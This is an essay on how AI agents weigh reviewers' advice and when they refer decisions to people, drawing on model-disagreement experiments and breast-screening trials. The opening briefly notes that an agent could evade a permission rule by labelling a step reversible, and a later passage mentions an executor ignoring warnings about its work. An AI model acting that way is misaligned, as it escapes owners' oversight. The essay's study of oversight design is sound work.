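Suppose a payment system is losing $200 an hour, and its owner will wake up in eight hours. Waiting costs $1,600. Restoring yesterday's version has a 90% chance of ending the losses. If the restore fails, the losses continue and sorting out the problem takes another $500 of work, so the expected cost is 0.1 × $2,100 = $210. Restoring the old version is clearly better, but the agent still needs permission. The owner can give this in advance by approving that one fallback for that one kind of failure. Without this requirement, the agent could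 get around the rule that it has to ask by calling a step reversible.

### When changing an answer helps

After a reviewer gives advice, the agent has to decide whether to change its answer. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) gives a condition under which such changes improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. Suppose the agent reverses a share *h* of its right answers, which does harm, and a share *b* of its wrong ones, which is beneficial. Reversing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right, so the agent gains (1 − *a*)*b* and loses *ah*. The change in accuracy is

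(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*.

This is positive only when

*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

For example, an agent that is right 90% of the time might reverse 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. In 100 cases, it corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but spoils 9 of its 90 right answers, so its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. It is four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but it would have to be nine times as likely to break even. A more accurate agent needs a stronger reason to change its answer, because the break-even ratio rises from 4 at 80% accuracy to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

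With more than two possible answers, the condition is stricter, because the agent can replace one wrong answer with another.

#### Tang and Lin's experiment

Tang and Lin tested this on 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical research, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt that was meant to settle it. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it to reconsider in three separate ways. In the first, they only asked it to think again. In the second, they added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and in the third, they also described that assistant as a specialist in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons or new evidence.

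The results with the supposed specialist were as follows. The first five models answered the full set of questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered a separate set of about 250 with slightly different prompts:

| Model | Right at first | Right answers reversed (*h*) | Wrong answers reversed (*b*) | *b*/*h* | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 points |
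| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Every model was more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, but only Claude Opus 4.8 did so selectively enough to improve its score. It changed just seven answers, correcting four mistakes and making three new ones, so the disagreement had little effect on its answers. Three other recent models lost between 2.7 and 8.8 points on the smaller set.

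Thinking again without any disagreement did less damage. Tang and Lin's reversal rates imply that the three commercial models among the first five lost about 1 to 4 points, while the two open models were almost unchanged.

The specialist label had mixed effects. GPT-4o-mini lost 5.2 more points when the other assistant was labelled a specialist than when it was anonymous, and Llama lost 3.8 more. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much either way, and Gemini did 2.4 points better with the label. For Claude and Gemini, the losses came from the disagreement itself.

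These losses probably overstate the harm that a real reviewer would do. The other assistant contradicted every answer, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. A real reviewer disagrees more often when the agent has made a mistake. If the two are equally accurate, the agent is right in only half of the cases they dispute, so *a* is 50% in those cases, and any model that is more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one will gain. With a weaker reviewer, *a* would be higher. A designer should therefore measure *a*, *b* and *h* on the cases that the actual reviewer disputes.

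#### When the other assistant gives reasons

In another test, the other assistant supported its answer with a short argument that GPT-4o-mini had written from the same excerpt. Adding the argument increased the share of answers that models reversed by 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 43.4% of its answers, and its accuracy fell by 28.4 points. Some of the increase in reversals may come from other differences between the prompts, since the researchers padded them with extra sentences to make their lengths similar.

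In a cleaner version without the extra sentences, the specialist's counterarguments led GPT-4o-mini to correct 70.0% of its mistakes but also to abandon 27.7% of its right answers. Because 91.8% of its first answers were right, its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. When an anonymous assistant gave the same argument, three commercial models were 4.4 to 5.6 points less likely to reverse their answers.

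Tang and Lin also told models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. When the other side gave no argument, this instruction cut harmful reversals from 171 to 76 across three models, while corrections rose from 39 to 45. It helped much less when the other side argued its case. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave in to 20.2% of wrong arguments with the instruction and 24.7% without it.

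An argument drawn from the same excerpt adds no new facts, so the agent can only judge how convincing it sounds. A fact the agent can check for itself is a better reason to change its answer.

How an agent weighs advice may also depend on whether it can see its first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model changed its answer up to 85% of the time when it received opposing advice and couldn't see its first answer. When it could see that answer, it became more confident in it. Language models can also give advice too little weight, as the executor in the ARIA tests did when it ignored warnings about its work.

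### How people use advice

People tend to make the opposite mistake and give advice too little weight. Psychologists study this with judge-advisor experiments, in which a person makes an estimate, sees somebody else's, and can then revise their own. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, and that advisors lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate, although using the advice still made them more accurate.

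Giving both estimates equal weight often works better. Suppose a data migration will take 10 hours. The agent estimates 7 hours and the reviewer 15, so they are wrong by 3 and 5 hours. The average is 11, which is wrong by only 1, because one estimate was too low and the other too high. If both had been too high, at 12 and 16 hours, the average would be wrong by 4 hours, which is better than the reviewer's error of 6 but worse than the agent's error of 2.

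If two people are equally accurate on average and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error (the root mean square) by 29%. Giving the other person's estimate a weight of only 30% still reduces it by 24%, so discounting advice this much keeps most of the benefit. Correlated errors reduce the benefit more. With a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel of models, averaging reduces the error by only 17%.

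Averaging can also make the agent's estimate worse if the reviewer is much less accurate. If their errors are independent and neither is consistently biased, an equal average beats the agent's own estimate only when the reviewer's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the agent's. If the reviewer's typical error is twice the agent's, the best weights are 20% for the reviewer's estimate and 80% for the agent's.

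People don't always discount advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists weighted their own first estimate at 0.55 and the AI system's at 0.44 when making their final estimate, close to an equal average. They moved towards the system's estimate whether or not it was better than their own.

People may also reject advice because of how it makes them look. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI system was right 85% of the time and could change their answer when it disagreed with them. The researchers made some participants more conscious of their image. This group followed the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they kept instead were right only about 25% of the time. Their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2%.

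This affects how an agent should word its advice to people. An owner who would lose face by following a machine's advice may find it easier to accept a fact she can check than a recommendation.

### Correcting a reviewer's answer

The agent can keep its own answer, adopt the reviewer's, or choose something in between. If the reviewer's mistakes follow a pattern, the agent can also correct for them. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may not be worth consulting as they stand, but they become useful once the agent subtracts the usual error.

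Let *h* now be the agent's own prediction and *M* the reviewer's answer. The final prediction is

*M* + Δ(*M* − *h*),

where Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The agent chooses the formula for Δ before it pays for the answer.

Suppose the agent predicts 0, and the true value is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. The reviewer's answer is always 0.3 too high, so it is either 0.6 or 0. Montreuil and colleagues measure loss by the square of the error. If a query costs 0.02, the possible costs are:

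| Choice | Error | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the agent's own prediction | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Adopt the reviewer's answer | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Subtract 0.3 from the reviewer's answer | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

A system that can only adopt answers would never query this reviewer, although the answer contains everything the agent needs.

The agent has to learn the correction from answers it has already received. For each reviewer, it fits a curve that predicts the error from the size of the disagreement and other known facts, such as the time of year. It also fits a shared curve to all the reviewers, which gives it a starting point for a new reviewer. It then combines the two corrections, giving more weight to whichever has worked better for that reviewer.

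Early corrections are poor because the agent has seen few answers, so a good reviewer can look useless at first. If the agent then stops asking, it never learns the right correction. The method avoids this by giving each reviewer a bonus for uncertainty. The agent queries a reviewer when

expected loss alone − expected loss after correction − fee + bonus

is above zero. It also limits the influence of some early results on its estimates. Montreuil and colleagues prove that under their assumptions, the total extra cost of learning grows no faster than about √*T* log *T* over *T* rounds, so the average extra cost per round approaches zero.

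They compared the method with seven others that adopted answers unchanged, on simulated data and three sets of weather data. It had the lowest cost on all four:

| Data | Cost with correction | Best method without correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne temperatures | 4.491 | 4.614 | 2.7% |
| Jena weather | 3.728 | 4.022 | 7.3% |
| Delhi weather | 2.592 | 2.637 | 1.7% |

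On the Jena data, the method also had the lowest cost at each of six query prices. It queried a reviewer in 96% of rounds at the lowest price and 0.1% at the highest, where its advantage almost disappeared. A standard method for choosing reviewers did equally well on three of the four datasets when the researchers gave it the same ability to correct answers, so most of the improvement seems to come from the corrections.

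The reviewers in these tests were programs or simulated sensors, and the agent learned the true value after every round. An agent that estimates how long jobs will take gets similar feedback when the jobs finish, but an agent that deletes tables usually doesn't. A correction can also go out of date. If a reviewer whose answers used to be 0.3 too high fixes the problem, subtracting 0.3 makes an accurate answer 0.3 too low.

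The method applies when the agent asks for advice about a quantity and is free to adjust the answer. It does not apply to requests for approval, because the agent must accept a refusal.

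## What clinical studies and human-AI experiments show

Medicine is an unusually good source of evidence on second opinions because doctors are more likely than AI agents to find out whether they were right. An agent that deletes a database table, for example, may never find out. Second readings are also routine in medicine. Germany's breast screening programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If both miss a cancer, symptoms or a later screening will often reveal it, and a biopsy can confirm it.

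A later cancer diagnosis doesn't always mean that the mammogram's readers made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied 119 interval cancers, which are cancers found between two screenings. Radiologists who reviewed the earlier mammograms found visible signs of cancer in 37 cases. In the other 82, the mammograms showed nothing that a more careful reader could have caught.

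### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two screening methods between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

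Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report the results at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, add the interval cancers from two years of follow-up:

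| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The radiologists saved about 970 hours at a reading speed of 50 mammograms an hour, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues assume in the trial's earlier safety analysis.

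The result for interval cancers is less certain. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that the AI method is not much worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues said that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

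The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should contain similar numbers of cancers, so many of the remaining 65 were probably tumours that would have been found later in the control group, or never. Finding a dangerous tumour early is useful, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cases were mostly small invasive cancers, with no increase in the low-grade growths that most often turn out to be harmless, which is encouraging. However, the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. Harmless tumours would also raise the share of known cancers found at screening, so that figure can't show whether the extra detections helped patients.

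#### What the trial shows about referral

MASAI is good evidence for AI support as a whole, but it can't show how much the referral rule contributed. The radiologists saw each woman's risk score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the mammogram once without help and then again with the AI's marks around suspicious spots. They also had instructions to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong. Any of these could explain the extra cancers found. A trial with four groups could separate the effects by testing the referral rule alone, the other AI information alone, both, and neither.

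Lång and colleagues deliberately showed the radiologists the scores. They expected high scores to make radiologists more suspicious and low scores to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The score therefore affected how carefully radiologists read each scan as well as how many of them read it. The radiologists didn't simply follow the score, since they called back only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group.

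Other studies hid the AI's results from radiologists while they were reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one of these, the prospective study ScreenTrustCAD, in which any case the AI scored above a set limit went to a meeting of radiologists, even if no reader had picked it out. Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI with two prospective studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that added AI to a single reader and found 4–5% more cancers than double reading. The larger gain in MASAI may come from showing radiologists the scores and marks, but the studies also used different software.

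In MASAI, at least one radiologist read each mammogram. The trial therefore tested whether one reviewer can replace two, not whether an AI system can decide alone.

#### The cancers that the score missed

Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group. Of these, 208 were in mammograms with a risk score of 10, and only six were in the 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. These counts suggest that the score is a very good guide to which cases need a second reader, but they may overstate its accuracy because they leave out cancers that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists searched hardest where the score was high.

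*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5%). Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for more than half of these interval cancers. Testing a referral rule only on mistakes that reviewers had already caught could similarly make the rule look more reliable than it is.

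A second reader might not have helped those women either, because some tumours don't show on a mammogram. The randomised ScreenTrustMRI trial, described in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, instead uses AI to choose women for an additional MRI, which is more sensitive. The MRI provides new evidence, whereas another opinion on the same mammogram might add nothing.

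### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that would let an AI decide some cases alone and defer the others to a clinician. CoDoC is a form of learning to defer that leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged. For each past case, it needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

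The designer first chooses a weight λ for sensitivity, the share of sick people the system identifies. Specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, gets the weight 1 − λ. CoDoC then estimates, for each AI score, whether deferring would raise the weighted total. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the AI clears every woman with a score below 0.5:

- Scores around 0.3 cover 2% of women with cancer and 1% of healthy women. Clinicians call back 60% of those with cancer and 10% of the healthy ones. Deferring raises sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.1, so the weighted total rises by 0.55 and CoDoC defers.
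- Scores around 0.05 cover 1% of women with cancer and 40% of healthy women. Clinicians call back 20% and 3% of them. Deferring raises sensitivity by 0.2 points but lowers specificity by 1.2, so the weighted total falls by 0.5 and CoDoC accepts the AI's answer.

When there are few past cancers to learn from, many different cut-offs fit the data equally well. CoDoC deals with this by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets, but it worked better than a simple search for the best cut-offs when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases.

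Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from British breast screening, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months:

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC and one reader, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
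| CoDoC and one reader, set to avoid false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC and two readers, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The version in the last row did slightly better than ordinary double reading on both measures, with a third of the work. The reported reduction in false positives is 25%, although these specificities give about 21%.

In one American dataset, CoDoC raised specificity to 90.9%, from 84.5% for the radiologists, and halved the number of readings. CoDoC and the radiologists both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, but the test included only about 30 cancers, so each missed about one.

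#### When no deferral rule can help

Researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from Dhaka, where the task was to decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. It reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the systems without lowering sensitivity, but it didn't improve the two strongest.

To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even with these advantages, it barely improved on the two strongest systems alone. In some cases the radiologists may have had knowledge that those systems lacked, but the systems' scores didn't show which cases those were.

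A designer can run the same check on past cases before building a referral system. If a rule chosen using the correct answers can't beat the agent alone, no rule based on the same signal will do better on new cases. The designer then needs another signal or another reviewer.

#### Tests since CoDoC

All the readings in these tests came from old records and were made by radiologists who saw an ordinary mix of patients. A radiologist who receives only the deferred cases would see more cancers and more puzzling images, and might read them differently. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the work theoretical and say the researchers did not carry it out in clinics.

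Later studies have extended the idea but have not fully closed this gap. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* presents a similar system for liver scans that reduced the need for a radiologist by 73.7–92.0% on its test sets.

*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD activity triage in teleophthalmology* applies a simpler rule to eye scans. The system defers when its score is in the middle of the range. Of 412 examinations, it would have deferred 89. It had misjudged 36 of these and 25 of the other 323, so its accuracy was about 60% on the deferred cases and 92% on the rest. Deferring about a fifth of the cases would send 59% of the mistakes to a person, but whether they were corrected would depend on how well that person judges borderline scans.

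MASAI is a much stronger test of how people and AI work together in practice, but the AI in that trial cleared nobody on its own. Neither MASAI nor the two later studies show what happens to patients when a system like CoDoC clears them on its own.

### Second opinions between doctors

Studies of doctors consulting each other often count how many diagnoses change as a result. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after referral to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The final diagnosis was distinctly different for 21% of patients, more precise for 66% and the same for 12%.

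Doctors mostly refer the patients who puzzle them, so the study doesn't show that a fifth of ordinary diagnoses are mistaken. The study also treated the later diagnosis as the standard and had no separate way to confirm it. The Mayo Clinic doctors saw the patients later, when there may have been new symptoms or test results.

Suppose a family doctor diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly. She refers 100 patients, including 30 of the 50 she got wrong. The specialist is right 90% of the time, whether or not the first diagnosis was right:

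| | Only the 100 puzzling patients go to the specialist | All 1,000 go to the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses corrected | 27 | 45 |
| Right diagnoses spoiled | 7 | 95 |
| Share of referred patients with one of these changes | 34% | 14% |
| Wrong diagnoses among all 1,000 afterwards | 30 | 100 |

In the first case, the specialist changes at least 34% of the diagnoses she sees, although the family doctor misdiagnoses only 5% of patients. The specialist's figure is much higher because she sees only selected patients. That selection also makes the referrals useful. If she saw everyone, she would change 140 diagnoses instead of 34, but the number of mistakes would double. The number of changes alone doesn't show the effect of selection or whether the referrals helped patients.

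Breast screening gives better evidence because later biopsies show which changes were right. In the British records used to test CoDoC, the first reader alone would have found about 10.0 cancers and called back about 71 healthy women per 1,000 screened. After the second reading and any third opinion, the figures were 10.8 and 38, so the extra opinions helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

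These are net figures, so they may include cases in which later readers overruled a correct first opinion. To measure both effects, researchers need to record every change in either direction and follow up the patients.

### People who decide with an AI's help

In many systems, a person sees an AI's answer and then makes the decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

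People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. In a task of identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In recognising fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI has made a mistake.

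Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that required a decision, such as choosing a diagnosis. They did relatively better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain on those was not clearly above zero.

An average over so many arrangements doesn't predict how well a particular one will work. But it shows that a designer should compare a combination with the better partner alone, because a harmful arrangement can look successful when compared with the weaker partner.

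#### Newer evidence

Newer evidence mostly fits this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of doctors who used AI. In the review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it. However, this was a single trial that used written cases and a model that is now old.

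AI helped more with finding things in images. In one trial of 685 patients, software that pointed out possible growths during a bowel examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. These results and MASAI don't contradict the meta-analysis, because the trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't. None of them had a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can't show whether doctors with AI did better than the better of the two alone.

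Relying on AI may also make a reviewer less accurate. In one study that Sánchez reviewed, doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign, not proof, because something else may have changed in the meantime. If the effect is real, a company can't measure its reviewers' accuracy once and assume it will last.

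Clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics ignored many of the AI recommendations that would have helped, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system in African primary healthcare*. They had lost confidence in the system because a minority of its replies didn't fit the case. Bad advice can therefore do harm even when nobody follows it, by leading clinicians to ignore good advice.

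#### Fixed rules for combining opinions

If neither judge sees the other's answer, a system can combine the two with a fixed rule. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Versus a Single Emergency Physician in Chest Radiograph Interpretation* compares two such rules for chest X-rays:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm if either the AI or the doctor sees a problem | 90.0% | 90.0% |
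| Raise an alarm only if both see a problem | 45.0% | 99.5% |

Depending on the rule used to combine them, the same two sets of opinions can find nine in ten problems or fewer than half. Missing a collapsed lung is usually worse than an unnecessary check, which favours the first rule. For the old orders table, the equivalent is to stop the deletion if either the agent or the reviewer has a doubt. The researchers calculated these results from separate readings by the AI and one doctor, so they don't show how the two would behave together.

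### What an agent's designer still has to measure

Most of these studies measure how well a whole arrangement works. A designer setting a referral rule needs more detail, such as how accurate the agent and the reviewer are on the cases the rule would refer, and how often the agent abandons a correct answer. MASAI provides neither figure. CoDoC requires the accuracy figures, but the ones it has for radiologists don't apply to database owners.

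A radiologist and an AI system look at the same image, so a second reading mostly adds another judgement. An AI agent may instead need a fact it lacks or the owner's permission. A reviewer who has that fact could help much more than a second radiologist does, and none of these studies measures the value of permission.

Even in medicine, it can be hard to say when a system should have asked for a second opinion. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests language models that can give a diagnosis, request more information or hand the case to a clinician. It counts a handover as no decision, rather than as right or wrong, because there are no clinically validated labels for when a handover is appropriate.

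MASAI's design is easier to transfer to AI agents than its results are. A company can randomly assign similar jobs to different referral rules, include a group in which the agent works alone, and keep tracking the jobs that nobody reviewed. The equivalent of an interval cancer is a harmful mistake discovered only later, such as when someone needs a deleted tax table in January. The company can count these mistakes without losing data if it renames tables for a year before deleting them and records which ones people ask for.

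Such a trial must be very large when mistakes are rare, because its precision depends mainly on how many mistakes occur. Among the 105,915 women in MASAI, there were only about 175 interval cancers. To compare two referral rules with the same precision, a company would need about 8,750 decisions if the agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of them, and about 1.75 million if it makes one in every 10,000. For mistakes that rare, making the action reversible is usually more practical than waiting for a trial to show which rule is safer.
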